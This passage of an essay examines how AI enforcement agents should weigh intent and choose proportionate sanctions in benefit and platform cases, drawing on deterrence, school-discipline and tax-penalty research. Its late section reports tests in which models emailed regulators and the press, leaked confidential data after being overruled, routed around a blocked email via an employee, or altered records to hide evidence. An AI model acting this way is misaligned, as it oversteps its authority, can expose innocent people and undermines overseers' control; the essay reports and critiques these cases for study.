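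Another reply is that the evidence is incomplete. A court should expect to see whatever a conscientious investigation would have found, and if it sees only a percentage, it has reason to suspect that nobody investigated. This reply applies to most of what benefit agencies do, because they can nearly always ask for a payslip, but it does not resolve the rodeo case, where there is nothing more to find.

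It is also unclear which group to use. The laundry worker is a hotel employee, but she may also be a first-time claimant with no previous errors, and the share of deliberate violations could be very different in each group. Critics answer that all evidence has this problem because it relies on statistics about groups. Even the altered payslip counts against her only because honest people rarely alter payslips.

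The philosopher Renée Jorgensen's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical and Individualized Evidence* suggests that neither kind of evidence is inherently better, and that how much support a conclusion needs depends on what is at stake if it is wrong. Relying on statistics exposes everyone in the group to new risks, while relying on a person's own voluntary conduct can lower the stakes. Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* accepts statistical prediction in policing but argues that people must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and to avoid those facts by choice. A claimant can choose not to alter a payslip, but she cannot choose her nationality, which the Dutch tax office's model used, and she has little control over what her colleagues report.

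An agency can use group statistics to decide which claims to check, as long as the check does little harm. Before it sanctions someone, it should also require evidence from her own conduct that would probably have looked different if she had made an honest mistake. Her correct reports in January and February would qualify, unlike her colleagues' record. Some people who lied will escape punishment under this rule, as Krauss's argument implies.

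## What zero-tolerance enforcement achieves

Weighing evidence of intent takes time, and some people who lied escape punishment anyway. An agency could avoid this work by adopting zero tolerance, which imposes a fixed and usually severe sanction for every violation, whatever the person knew or intended. The laundry worker who reported $1,150 instead of $1,420 might then lose her food assistance for a year without anyone having to find out why she entered the wrong figure.

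### The case for a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty is predictable, because a claimant can look up the penalty for a wrong figure. It also treats people alike, since a caseworker can't excuse a claimant she likes and ban another whose accent she distrusts. And it gives nobody a reason to invent an excuse. This matters a great deal if a language model is the judge, because the models that Markowitz and Levine tested were barely better than chance at spotting lies, and a dishonest claimant can now ask another model to write her a convincing story.

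Severe penalties may also make people more careful. Someone who could lose a year of benefits has a reason to read the form twice, so the threat might prevent some honest mistakes as well as lies. But it can't prevent mistakes that people make even when they are careful, such as following a caseworker's wrong advice, and it may scare eligible people out of applying.

Most of these advantages don't require a severe penalty. A $40 fine for every wrong figure would be as predictable and equal as a year's ban, and would leave as little room for excuses. The ban needs a separate justification, usually that it deters more people.

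### Schools

American schools adopted zero tolerance from drug enforcement in the early 1990s. One ten-year-old girl found a small knife in her lunchbox, where her mother had put it to cut an apple. She immediately handed it to her teacher, and the school expelled her for possessing a weapon. A classmate who later found a knife in her own bag would have had good reason not to report it.

*Are Zero Tolerance Policies Effective in the Schools?*, a 2008 review by an American Psychological Association task force, found little evidence for the assumptions behind the policy. Suspension and expulsion rates varied widely between schools, and seemed to depend as much on the school and its staff as on what pupils did. Suspended pupils tended to misbehave more afterwards. Schools that suspended more pupils had worse ratings for school climate, and lower achievement even when researchers allowed for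 differences such as family income. Schools were also two to three times as likely to suspend Black pupils as white ones, and neither poverty nor worse behaviour explained the gap.

These findings don't show what zero tolerance caused. The suspended pupils may already have been heading for trouble, and a school with many disruptive pupils will probably have both more suspensions and a worse climate. The task force called the research insufficient to evaluate the policy and gave no combined estimate of its effect. Its review is better evidence that advocates had little research to support the policy than that the policy did harm.

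Bacher-Hicks, Billings and Deming (2019), in *The School to Prison Pipeline*, came much closer to measuring cause and effect. In 2002, Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools in North Carolina redrew its school boundaries after a court ended the use of race in assigning pupils, and about half of all students changed schools. Children from the same neighbourhood and school could now be sent to schools with very different approaches to discipline. The researchers followed 26,246 middle-school students and measured each school's strictness by how many days it had suspended students before the change, adjusting for student characteristics such as test scores and race.

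*Proving the School-to-Prison Pipeline*, published in Education Next, compares an average school with one that is one standard deviation stricter, at about the 84th percentile. Students assigned to the stricter school spent 0.38 more days a year suspended, an increase of 16%. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to be arrested between the ages of 16 and 21, 2.5 points more likely to go to jail and 1.7 points more likely to drop out of high school. Among all the students, 19% were arrested at least once between those ages. The effect on arrests was larger for Black and Hispanic students (3.9 points) than for others (2.7 points). White boys at stricter schools had slightly higher test scores, perhaps because the schools had removed disruptive classmates, but they too were more likely to be arrested later.

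This study is strong evidence against heavy use of suspension, but it did not test fixed penalties. All the schools had the same code of conduct, and the differences in suspensions came mainly from principals, who had wide discretion. When a strict principal moved to a new school, suspensions there went up. An advocate of zero tolerance could reasonably cite this as proof that discretion is unfair.

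The district later limited discretion in another way. From 2017-18, principals needed the superintendent's approval to suspend children in kindergarten through second grade, and those suspensions fell by 90% in the first year. A benefits agency could similarly require a second official to approve every ban, but not every decision to let a claimant off.

### Certainty and severity

Nagin's *Deterrence*, which restates and refines his 2013 review, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13% compared with similar places.

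The evidence that harsher punishment deters people is much weaker. A Virginia programme that threatened armed offenders with far longer sentences had no apparent effect. In Florida, punishment becomes much harsher at 18, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People who risked 25 years or more in prison for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a similar group who did not. But the cost of imprisoning people for that long probably far exceeded the benefit.

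In another randomised experiment, the threat of a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Nagin infers that a consequence has to be unpleasant to deter people, but that making an already severe one harsher adds little.

The chance that an offender is punished is the product of several probabilities, including the chance of being caught and the chance of being punished once caught. Zero tolerance raises only the chance of punishment after capture, while nearly all the evidence in this research concerns the chance of capture. Advocates of zero tolerance might cite the research because their policy makes punishment certain, but Nagin says the studies he relies on do not cover whether mandatory imprisonment after capture deters anyone.

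Automated speed cameras are a closer comparison for an AI enforcer, because they fine every driver above a set speed and no officer decides whom to excuse. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, tracked more than a million cars through camera zones in a suburb of Prague. Drivers more than 14 km/h over the limit got a ticket for about $40, and the fine rose to about $85 above a second threshold. The researchers compared cars just above each threshold with cars just below it, because the drivers in the two groups probably differed little except in the penalty.

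Getting a ticket cut the share of trips above the speed limit from 30% to 20%, and the chance of another ticket by 70%. The effect was still there two years later. On average, a higher fine had no statistically significant further effect, though it slowed drivers when conditions favoured speeding.

A fixed penalty clearly worked here, but it was small, and the police ignored anyone less than 14 km/h over the limit. After a ticket, most drivers who slowed down stayed just below the legal limit instead of using that margin. An agency could similarly ignore small discrepancies in reported earnings without necessarily encouraging people to create them.

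Other traffic studies suggest that severity can matter. Dušek and Traxler cite Hansen, who found that tougher penalties for drunk driving reduced reoffending further, and Goncalves and Mello, who found that drivers given more lenient fines reoffended more. The case for moderate penalties is therefore stronger than for trivial ones.

### When software catches nearly everyone

An AI agent that compares every report with payroll records could raise the chance of detection enormously. Suppose a claimant gains $65 a month by hiding some of her pay. If the agency catches her, she repays the $65 and also pays a penalty, F. If p is the probability that it catches her, her average gain from lying is:

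(1 − p) × $65 − p × F

The gain disappears when F reaches $65 × (1 − p) / p. Suppose also that 10,000 claimants misreport their pay, 9,500 of them by mistake, and that the agency is equally likely to catch honest and dishonest ones.

| Chance of detection | Penalty that removes the gain from lying | Honest people punished under zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $585 | 950 |
| 50% | $65 | 4,750 |
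| 90% | About $7 | 8,550 |

Better detection reduces the need for a severe penalty but increases the number of honest people who receive it. A harsh rule may have seemed bearable when inspectors caught one violation in ten. If an agency adds an AI agent that catches nine in ten and leaves the rule unchanged, it will punish nine times as many honest people, even though it no longer needs such a severe penalty to deter violations.

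The calculation assumes that claimants know the odds and weigh them against the money. Few people do this precisely, and many would hardly notice a $7 penalty, so an agency should set the figure higher. Fraud may also respond less to enforcement than other crimes do. Nagin writes that in September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected.

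Nagin also distinguishes police who catch offenders afterwards from police whose presence prevents the offence, and he thinks most of the deterrence comes from the second role. An agent that compares records in August and sends a demand for March is playing the first role. A form would be closer to the second if it warned the claimant, as she typed $1,150, that her employer had reported a different amount. The warning would discourage a liar and also help someone who had misread her payslip.

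It is less clear whether a penalty has to be quick. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks speed second, behind the likelihood of punishment and ahead of its severity. But when Dušek and Traxler studied the timing of speeding tickets, they found no robust difference between the effects of quick and delayed tickets. They did find a large benefit from sending tickets sooner, because drivers who got them sooner also slowed down sooner. Similarly, if a claimant enters the wrong figure every month, telling her in April instead of December would spare her eight more months of debt, whether or not the agency penalises her.

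### Aviation after 2015

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its enforcement policy in June 2015 to rely less on penalties. In the order, the FAA recognised that some violations come from "simple mistakes, lack of understanding, or diminished skills", according to *FAA Sends New Compliance Philosophy to FSDOs* (2015) by EAA, an association of aviation enthusiasts that had worked with the FAA on the policy. Inspectors now deal with many of these violations through counselling, training or changes to procedures.

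FAA inspectors still take enforcement action when they find a significant safety risk or reckless or intentional conduct, such as a pilot deliberately flying into restricted airspace without clearance. They must refer a case for possible legal action if the person fails to complete the agreed correction, and they may do so for repeated violations. In a press release, the FAA (2015) promised to keep "zero tolerance" for intentional recklessness, falsification and repeat failures. This use of the term is unusual because inspectors have to consider the pilot's intent before applying it.

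Two years later an FAA official called the policy an "overwhelming success". According to his figures, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, enforcement actions had fallen by 70% and the agency had corrected more than 8,000 safety issues without them. But these are measures of what inspectors did, and they don't show whether pilots flew more safely.

The change was also smaller than the 70% figure suggests. According to AIN (2020), an aviation news outlet, administrative actions such as warning letters fell from 6,000 a year in 2012 to 2,000 by 2020, while legal actions, which carry heavier penalties such as fines, declined only slightly. Inspectors seem mostly to have replaced warning letters with counselling.

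GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy improved safety. Only three of the eight offices responsible had begun to assess its effects, and three had no plans to. The auditors also mentioned that the FAA had let an airline operate for nearly two years while many of its aircraft broke weight and balance rules, one of several events that raised doubts about the agency's enforcement. By May 2025 the FAA had completed four years of annual assessments, but it reported the results internally.

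Aviation shows that a regulator can stop penalising many honest mistakes while still punishing deliberate violations. It doesn't yet provide good public evidence that this makes people comply more.

### Cooperation when actions misfire

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied accidents more directly by having 384 people play a laboratory game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, at Harvard. In each round, both players chose whether to cooperate, by paying a small amount to give the other player a larger one, or to defect and keep the money. Both did better if they both cooperated than if they both defected, but either could gain in a single round by defecting. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

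In most versions, the computer also reversed one move in eight at random. Players saw what their partner did but not what the partner meant to do, so a player who saw a defection was in much the same position as a caseworker who sees a wrong figure.

The game's equivalent of zero tolerance is a strategy called Grim, which permanently stops cooperating after one defection. If a partner always tries to cooperate, the chance that none of her moves misfires in eight rounds is (7/8)⁸, or about 34%, so Grim would stop cooperating with this honest partner in about two games out of three. A player who waits for two defections in a row would retaliate against her in only about one game in ten. Against someone who tries to defect every round, waiting usually delays retaliation by only one round.

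Most participants were lenient in this way. In the versions where players could sustain cooperation, they cooperated in 63 to 77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42% in games without errors. The most successful strategies overlooked the first defection, and many also returned to cooperation after punishing. Another team successfully repeated the experiment in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications. When the benefit of cooperating was only 1.5 times its cost, however, players earned most by always defecting.

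People can also exploit leniency. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating will rarely defect twice in a row, so a partner who waits for two consecutive defections will rarely punish him. Fudenberg and colleagues looked for players who did this and found no significant number. But their players had to guess each other's strategies, whereas users of a platform that publishes a two-strike rule know how many violations they can commit without being punished. The platform could reduce this problem by counting violations over several months instead of only consecutive ones.

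*It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) reports a follow-up experiment in which players could see what their partner had intended as well as what happened. Cooperation rose from 32% to 60% when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, and from 59% to 75% when it was four times the cost. The higher rates were at least close to those in games without errors. When a partner's intention and action differed, players responded to the intention 82% of the time. They also used simpler strategies, which suggests that players in the first experiment waited for a second defection partly to work out what their partner meant.

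This supports judging people by intent when an enforcer can see it. The players saw intent perfectly, but an AI agent will not. Suppose an agent could recognise three quarters of accidents as accidents, roughly the accuracy of the better lie-detection programs. If it ended cooperation whenever it thought a defection was deliberate, it would wrongly do so with an honest partner in about 22% of eight-round games. That is much better than Grim's 66%, but worse than the 10% for a player who ignores intentions and waits for a second defection. An agent with only a rough idea of intent may therefore do better to correct the first violation and see whether another follows.

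The game simplifies real enforcement. Its players were equals who could punish each other, while a claimant can't do much to an agency that punishes her wrongly. They also played for small sums, about $22 a session on average. A real misunderstanding, unlike the game's random errors, tends to recur until someone corrects it.

### How far the findings carry over to software

Some of the evidence against zero tolerance in schools is about how people applied it. Software can give the same penalty for the same recorded facts every time, which the schools did not do. But bias can affect the earlier decision about whether someone broke a rule. The American Psychological Association's task force suggested that schools may punish Black pupils more severely for offences that are less serious or depend on judgment. A classifier that decides which posts count as "harassment" makes a similar judgment,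 and a fixed penalty would apply any bias in that judgment consistently.

Some of the harm to pupils may also be specific to their age. The task force noted that adolescents are worse than adults at judging risks and controlling impulses, and a suspended pupil misses lessons. Benefit claimants are usually adults, but a ban takes away money they need for food.

None of these studies tested benefit sanctions. The speed-camera result is a poor guide to them because, as Dušek and Traxler explain, the fines they studied were too small to affect drivers' finances much, while large fines can change people's behaviour by making them poorer. A claimant who loses her food assistance might find more work, or she might miss rent and stop opening the agency's letters. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar claimants who were and were not sanctioned, and measure hardship as well as employment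 and later violations.

Pilots are also a special group because they have training, a licence to lose, and are themselves in danger if they make a mistake. A regulator that counsels a pilot can also recognise him next time. Many platforms use strikes, removing a user's first few rule-breaking posts before restricting the account, which resembles the lenient strategies in the game. This works less well against a spammer who opens fifty accounts and uses up the strikes on each. A platform might reasonably be more lenient with accounts that have a long history, or with users whose identity it has checked, though this would disadvantage honest newcomers. Prompts before posting avoid the problem because nobody has to decide who deserves leniency. Wang and colleagues noted that earlier research found prompts and warnings can reduce offensive language.

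### Where a fixed response is defensible

A small fixed penalty, such as a speeding ticket, can be reasonable where violations are easy to confirm and investigating each excuse would cost more than the fine. Some drivers will be fined for an honest mistake, but they lose only $40.

A severe fixed penalty is much harder to justify because it treats everyone in a category as a deliberate violator. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the penalty is justified only when more than 90% of the people in the category are deliberate violators. In the invented example, only 5% of under-reported earnings violations were deliberate, so zero tolerance would punish 19 honest people for every deliberate violator.

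Zero tolerance might suit categories of violation that have few innocent explanations. The American Psychological Association's task force accepted that schools can't allow weapons, drugs or serious threats, and recommended reserving zero-tolerance removals for the most serious behaviour. But the girl with the knife in her lunchbox had broken a weapons rule, so even a serious category can include innocent people. Her school could have required staff to take away every knife immediately, then asked how it got there before deciding whether to punish anyone.

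The marketplace could likewise take down every listing for the recalled cot without banning every seller. A forged payslip is a better candidate for a fixed ban, since people rarely forge documents by accident. The agency would still have to establish who forged it, because a claimant might have passed on a payslip that her employer had altered to hide part of her wages from the tax office.

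## Choosing a proportionate response

An enforcer can be right about the violation and still respond too harshly. A Dutch parent broke the rule by paying €200 too little towards her childcare, but the tax office demanded €10,000 from her. The legal requirement of proportionality would have ruled this out. Under it, a measure must serve its aim, be no harsher than needed, and not do more harm than good.

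### The four-part test

Courts in Germany, Canada, Britain and several other places break proportionality into four steps. The UK Supreme Court set out a widely cited version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013).

1. The measure must have a legitimate aim, important enough to justify limiting someone's rights.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it can actually help to achieve that aim. In *Bank Mellat* the court quashed an order that shut one Iranian bank out of the British market, because other banks posed much the same risk and the government could not justify singling this one out.
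3. It must be necessary. If a milder measure would work about as well, the enforcer has to use that instead.
4. It must strike a fair balance, so that the harm to the person does not outweigh what the measure adds.

American courts do not generally use this test, so the laundry worker could not rely on it against her state. An agency or platform can still use it to check its own plans.

Suppose the online marketplace wants to suspend a seller for 30 days because she listed a recalled cot. Protecting babies is a legitimate aim. Suspension is suitable only if she might list the cot again, since taking down the listing already removes the danger. Even then, it fails the necessity step, because the marketplace can block that model and leave the rest of her shop open. If she evades the block by listing the cot under another name, a suspension becomes much easier to justify.

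Now suppose the benefits agency wants to stop the laundry worker's food assistance while it looks into the $270. Stopping it would achieve the agency's aim of not overpaying her, but the suspected overpayment is only $65 a month. If she receives the average SNAP benefit of $341, a complete stop would also take away $276 a month that she is owed even if the agency is right. Withholding only the disputed $65 would prevent the same overpayment. A complete stop might pass the test if the agency had good evidence that the whole claim was false, for example that someone had filed it under a stolen name.

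In 2019, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed whether benefit sanctions were proportionate. The law cut a jobseeker's basic income by 30% for a first breach of duty, such as refusing suitable work, by 60% for a second within a year and by 100% for a third. Each cut lasted three months. The court accepted the 30% cut but rejected the larger ones, partly because the government had no good evidence that they worked better. It also required officials to make exceptions for hardship and to end a cut once the person cooperated.

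### Fines that rise with fault

The four-part test rules out excessive penalties but doesn't set their size. Schedule 24 of the UK's *Finance Act 2007* sets penalties for errors in tax returns as a share of the tax the error could have cost. The penalty is 30% for a careless error, 70% for a deliberate one, and 100% for a deliberate error that the taxpayer also concealed. A taxpayer who took reasonable care owes the tax but no penalty. HMRC's *CH401100*, a page of the UK tax authority's staff manual, requires officers to establish the behaviour behind an error before they decide whether a penalty is due. If an officer finds a careless error before the taxpayer reports it, the taxpayer's full cooperation can still reduce the penalty from 30% to 15%.

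In 2013 the Netherlands raised benefit fines from 10% to 100% of the overpaid amount and removed a cap of €2,269, according to VNG (2016), the association of Dutch municipalities. In November 2014 the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for most benefit cases, ruled that fines this heavy needed closer scrutiny. It compared them with criminal and tax fines, for which the authorities have to show intent or gross negligence, and concluded that officials could not simply fine everyone 100%.

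The government wrote the ruling into a decree, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 19 september 2016* (2016). It set the fine at 100% of the overpayment for intent, 75% for gross negligence, 50% for ordinary fault and 25% for reduced fault, for example where the agency was partly to blame. Officials could give a warning instead if the overpayment was no more than €150, or if the claimant corrected her mistake within 60 days and before anyone found it.

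The agency had to prove intent or gross negligence, but officials could presume ordinary fault once they had established the violation. The claimant then had to show why her fine should be less than 50% of the overpayment. A poor command of Dutch did not count in her favour, because the government expected her to find someone who could explain the letters. Many people who made honest mistakes must therefore have faced the 50% fine, well above the British rate for carelessness.

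In June 2026 the government proposed to abandon the four levels. The social affairs ministry's draft decree, *Ontwerpbesluit tot aanpassing van het Boetebesluit socialezekerheidswetten*, would set the normal fine at 5% of the overpayment, or 15% in aggravated cases. The table applies all three scales to the laundry worker's overpayments of $65 a month, which total $780 over a year. She would also have to repay the $780.

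| Her conduct | UK tax scale | Dutch scale of 2016 | Dutch draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took reasonable care | None | None | None |
| Careless | $234 | $390 | $39, or a warning |
| Deliberate | $546 | $780 | $117 |
| Deliberate and concealed | $780 | $780 | $117 |

The ministry's main reason was that people could not pay. Dutch courts had ruled that a fine must not leave someone on a bare minimum income for long, so officials often reduced fines. In 2022 the average fine was 7% of the overpayment at municipalities, and 13% and 17% at the two national benefit agencies. The new rates are close to these averages, and claimants would no longer need to know they could ask for a reduction.

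The 15% fine weakens deterrence. Someone who repays everything plus 15% when caught still gains on average from lying unless the agency catches at least 87% of liars. With a 100% fine, catching half is enough. The ministry reserves prosecution for the worst cases, in principle those above €50,000, which leaves a wide range of smaller frauds profitable. The 15% rate applies not only to proven intent but also to some categories of violation, such as undeclared savings or regular income, so a claimant could pay the higher rate without anyone showing that she lied.

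The draft depends on a bill that the Dutch lower house passed on 2 July 2026 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Under the version in the records of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, officials would choose between a warning and a fine based on how serious the violation was, how far the person was to blame and how far the agency had caused it. They would have to impose a fine for forged documents. Members also voted to let agencies keep reclaiming overpayments from up to twenty years back if fraud caused them.

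### Suspending users under the Digital Services Act

Platforms in Europe have no such scale of penalties. Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* (2025) reproduces, requires them to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content", but only after a warning and for a reasonable period.

The platform has to judge each case individually, considering at least how many illegal items the user posted, what share of the user's posts were illegal, how serious the items and their consequences were, and what the user intended, if it can tell. The share matters because a news archive with five illegal videos among 10,000 has probably been careless at worst, while a user who posts five illegal videos among the first six on a new account is probably doing it deliberately.

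The qualification about intention is sensible because when intent is unclear, the platform can use the other factors instead of guessing. But the article doesn't specify how much each factor should count or how long a suspension should last, so two platforms could lawfully treat the same user very differently. A platform would have to settle both points before an AI agent could apply them consistently.

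### Starting with persuasion

Article 23's warning before suspension is a small example of the approach Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured an enforcer's options as a pyramid. Persuasion and explanation form the wide base, where most cases should end. Warning letters come next, followed by civil and then criminal penalties, with the loss of a licence at the top. The enforcer moves up when someone refuses to cooperate and back down when they start to comply.

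Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion takes few resources and that most people are willing to comply at least some of the time. Punishing willing people can turn them into resentful opponents. But people listen to a polite request more readily when they know that severe sanctions may follow. The approach resembles the lenient strategies that did best in the cooperation experiments.

Britain may soon do something similar with tax errors. In July 2026 the government published draft legislation, *Correction of errors*, that would let the tax authority send a notice asking a taxpayer to correct a suspected error or explain why there isn't one. A careless taxpayer would pay no penalty if she corrected the error by the deadline and had received no other notice in the previous six years. If she did not comply, the authority would presume she had been careless unless she showed that she had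 taken reasonable care.

The draft is harsher on people who learn of an error and don't correct it. Existing law generally treats an originally innocent error as careless in these cases, but the draft would treat it as deliberate, which raises the maximum penalty from 30% to 70%. LITRG, a group that speaks for low-income taxpayers, objects that this is a significant change in how the law determines behaviour. The objection seems right. Someone who keeps quiet about a known error is at fault, but she may have been frightened or overwhelmed, and her later silence doesn't show that the original error was deliberate. A separate penalty for failing to correct an error would give her the same incentive to correct it without labelling the original mistake deliberate.

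A more general objection to responsive regulation is that it under-punishes a grave first offence. If a gang uses stolen identities to claim $50,000 in food assistance, a friendly letter would be plainly inadequate, and the gang would be gone before the agency could send a second. Braithwaite answers that starting with the mildest response is a presumption, which an enforcer can override in a serious case. American aviation inspectors follow a similar rule when they counsel a pilot for a slip but take legal action for a deliberate violation, even a first one.

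Making exceptions for grave cases is a good answer, but it gives up part of the method's appeal, which is that an enforcer that always starts with persuasion can put off judging intent. With exceptions, the enforcer has to recognise the grave cases from the start. It can limit this difficulty by basing the exceptions on facts it can check, such as a forged document or a stolen identity, rather than on suspicions about motive.

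Escalating in response to defiance is also risky, because a person who disputes a debt in good faith can look defiant. An agency should never count an appeal, or a request to see the evidence, as a refusal to cooperate.

### A ladder for an AI agent

An operator could turn these ideas into six steps for an agent. The agent should start at the lowest step that deals with the problem and move up only when it has enough evidence to justify the next one.

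| Step | Evidence needed | Can anyone undo it? | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the record or remove the post | A confirmed violation; nothing about intent | Yes, if the operator keeps the original | The agent; a caseworker for any debt |
| Explain the rule and the right answer | The same | There is little to undo, though wrong advice can cause new mistakes | The agent |
| Warn | Carelessness, or a repeat after the person understood the explanation | Yes, by withdrawing it and deleting it from the file | The agent drafts it; a caseworker approves it if it could count towards a later sanction |
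| Restrict reversibly, for example by holding only the disputed amount | A specific sign that losses or harm will continue | Mostly, with back payment, but not any hardship in the meantime | The agent for a few days within set limits; a caseworker after that |
| Suspend or disqualify for a fixed period | Evidence from the person's own conduct of at least recklessness, above the threshold for a severe sanction, and a chance for her to answer it | Only in part, since back payment can't restore missed meals or lost customers | A human official, never the agent |
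| Refer to a human investigator | Specific signs of forgery, organised fraud or large losses | The investigator can close the case, but not undo the intrusion | A caseworker, on the agent's proposal |

Referral comes last because the agent's part in the case ends there. It needs less evidence than a suspension, since the investigator's job is to find out what happened. An agent may propose it without having taken the other steps first. The referral should include whatever counts in the person's favour, such as a confusing form, so that the investigator doesn't begin with a one-sided file.

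OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behavior, contains a similar preference for steps that are easy to reverse. A model asked to clean up a mailbox, for instance, should suggest archiving old promotional messages instead of deleting them. The same rules require every grant of independent authority to have a time limit. Restrictions that an enforcement agent imposes should also have one, so that a claimant does not go without money because a caseworker forgot to look at her file.

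### One claimant at three levels of fault

Suppose first that the laundry worker made a mistake. Her reports match her take-home pay every month, and many other claimants have misread the same box. The agent corrects the March figure and shows her which line of the payslip to use. A caseworker confirms the debt and offers instalments. Under SNAP's rules the debt is $81, because the worker reported some of her earnings late. The worker gets no warning, and the agency should fix the form.

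In the careless version, she reads the explanation in April and picks the right figure from a sample payslip. In June she enters her take-home pay again, and says she filled in the form on her phone after a night shift without looking. This justifies a warning, and a caseworker could also ask her to attach a payslip to her next three reports. Stopping her benefit would be excessive. SNAP would still class the overpayment as an inadvertent household error, which carries no disqualification.

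In the version with fraud, the agent asks for her March payslip, and she sends one showing $1,150 in pay before tax. The hotel's copy of the same payslip shows $1,420. Explaining the rule would not help if she altered the document, so the agent keeps both copies, asks a caseworker to withhold the disputed $65 a month, and proposes a referral. The investigator still has to ask her and the hotel who changed the figure. If she did, and a hearing confirms it, SNAP prescribes a 12-month disqualification for a first intentional violation. If the hotel gave her a false payslip, the hotel becomes the suspect and she goes back to the first step.

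### When an agent finds wrongdoing during another job

An agent may also come across suspected wrongdoing that nobody asked it to look for. Suppose the hotel uses one to prepare its payroll, and the agent notices that a clerk has moved overtime from one employee number to another. The clerk could be stealing wages or correcting an earlier mistake.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 found signs of falsified drug-trial data and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration. The model copied in the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news outlet ProPublica, according to Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh*, an article for compliance officers. It was partly prompted to do this, since its instructions had told it to act boldly on its values. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* attributes most of the public outrage to people who misunderstood such conditions.

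The programmer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which tests how often models contact government agencies or the media when they find evidence of fraud and have an email tool. According to Simon Willison, another programmer, it counts only outside contacts and ignores emails to people inside the company. Willison ran a version of it himself and concluded that the models "pretty much all will" report the company. This test, too, had a version that told models to act boldly.

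By the summer of 2026, outside reporting seemed rarer, at least in a different scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 13 models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The company's leaders reviewed the model's concern and rejected it. In 260 runs, 20 per model, the models sent confidential information outside the company nine times. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, and six other models did so once each. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these figures don't predict how often models would do this in ordinary work.

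The count also leaves out indirect disclosure. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors but was blocked. It then gave evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that Anthropic said the study demonstrated "clear misaligned behaviour". Lynch and colleagues are less categorical about this case. The model's concern was legitimate, and they find Anthropic's written principles ambiguous about what it should have done.

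Another scenario produced both overreaction and complicity. A founder who is closing his start-up has paid himself $35,000 and asks an agent to send investors a figure that leaves out the payment. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the contents of his files to the company's lawyer and then, after he had told it to stop, warned the investors. Complicity was far more common. In 119 of 260 runs, models altered company records in ways that could hide evidence, although some models did so rarely or never.

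Lynch and colleagues recommend that a model in this position refuse further help, because refusing does much less damage if the model is wrong about the person's guilt. An email to a regulator or a newspaper can't be undone and may expose private information about someone innocent. The agent also has only some of the facts. In an example from astrangeattractor's *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an assistant finds that someone has removed software tests and suspects misconduct. It looks further, learns that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and files no report. The hotel's payroll manager might explain the moved overtime just as quickly.

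Errors are more serious when an agent handles many cases. Suppose companies give an agent a million bookkeeping jobs, each for a different client, and 1,000 involve fraud. If the agent suspected 90% of the guilty clients and 1% of the honest ones, and reported everyone it suspected, it would report 900 guilty clients and 9,990 innocent ones. A human accountant with the same error rates would accuse far fewer people over a career.

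An agent also needs the authority to act on what it finds. OpenAI's rules forbid its models to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality" on their own initiative, and give whistleblowing as an example. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". An agency can permit an enforcement agent to report the violations it is checking for, but that permission doesn't cover everything else the agent reads. If the agent suspects from the laundry worker's payslips that the hotel is evading tax, it should tell the caseworker and leave the decision to her.

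However, the responsible human may be the wrongdoer. Telling the founder about the $35,000 would only prompt him to hide it better. Radical Compliance asks why Claude did not first report the misconduct inside the company. An operator can make that possible by naming a second contact, such as a lawyer or compliance officer, whom the agent may approach when its usual supervisor is implicated. The agent should also stop work on the suspicious task, say that it has stopped, and leave the records unchanged.

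Some wrongdoing will go unreported under this rule, because the second contact may also be involved or may do nothing. This is a serious drawback when lives are at risk. In such cases, OpenAI leaves the decision to people. Automated monitoring looks for signs of misuse, and after human review the company may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

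## Hearing the person and correcting wrong decisions

An agent can respond mildly and still be wrong to act against someone who broke no rule. The laundry worker may know things that aren't in any file, such as what a caseworker told her over the phone, and the agency will learn them only if it asks her. It should ask before it decides, because a wrong decision can take months to reverse.

### From notice to repair

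The agency should first notify the worker of the month in question, the two figures it is relying on and where each came from. She then needs enough time to find her payslip and get advice. The agency's first question should be neutral, since it wants information and an accusation would only make her defend herself. If it still suspects a deliberate violation after she answers, it should tell her so, show her the evidence and let her respond. It can then decide, giving reasons that address what she told it. She should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision, and if she wins, the agency has to repair the harm the decision caused.

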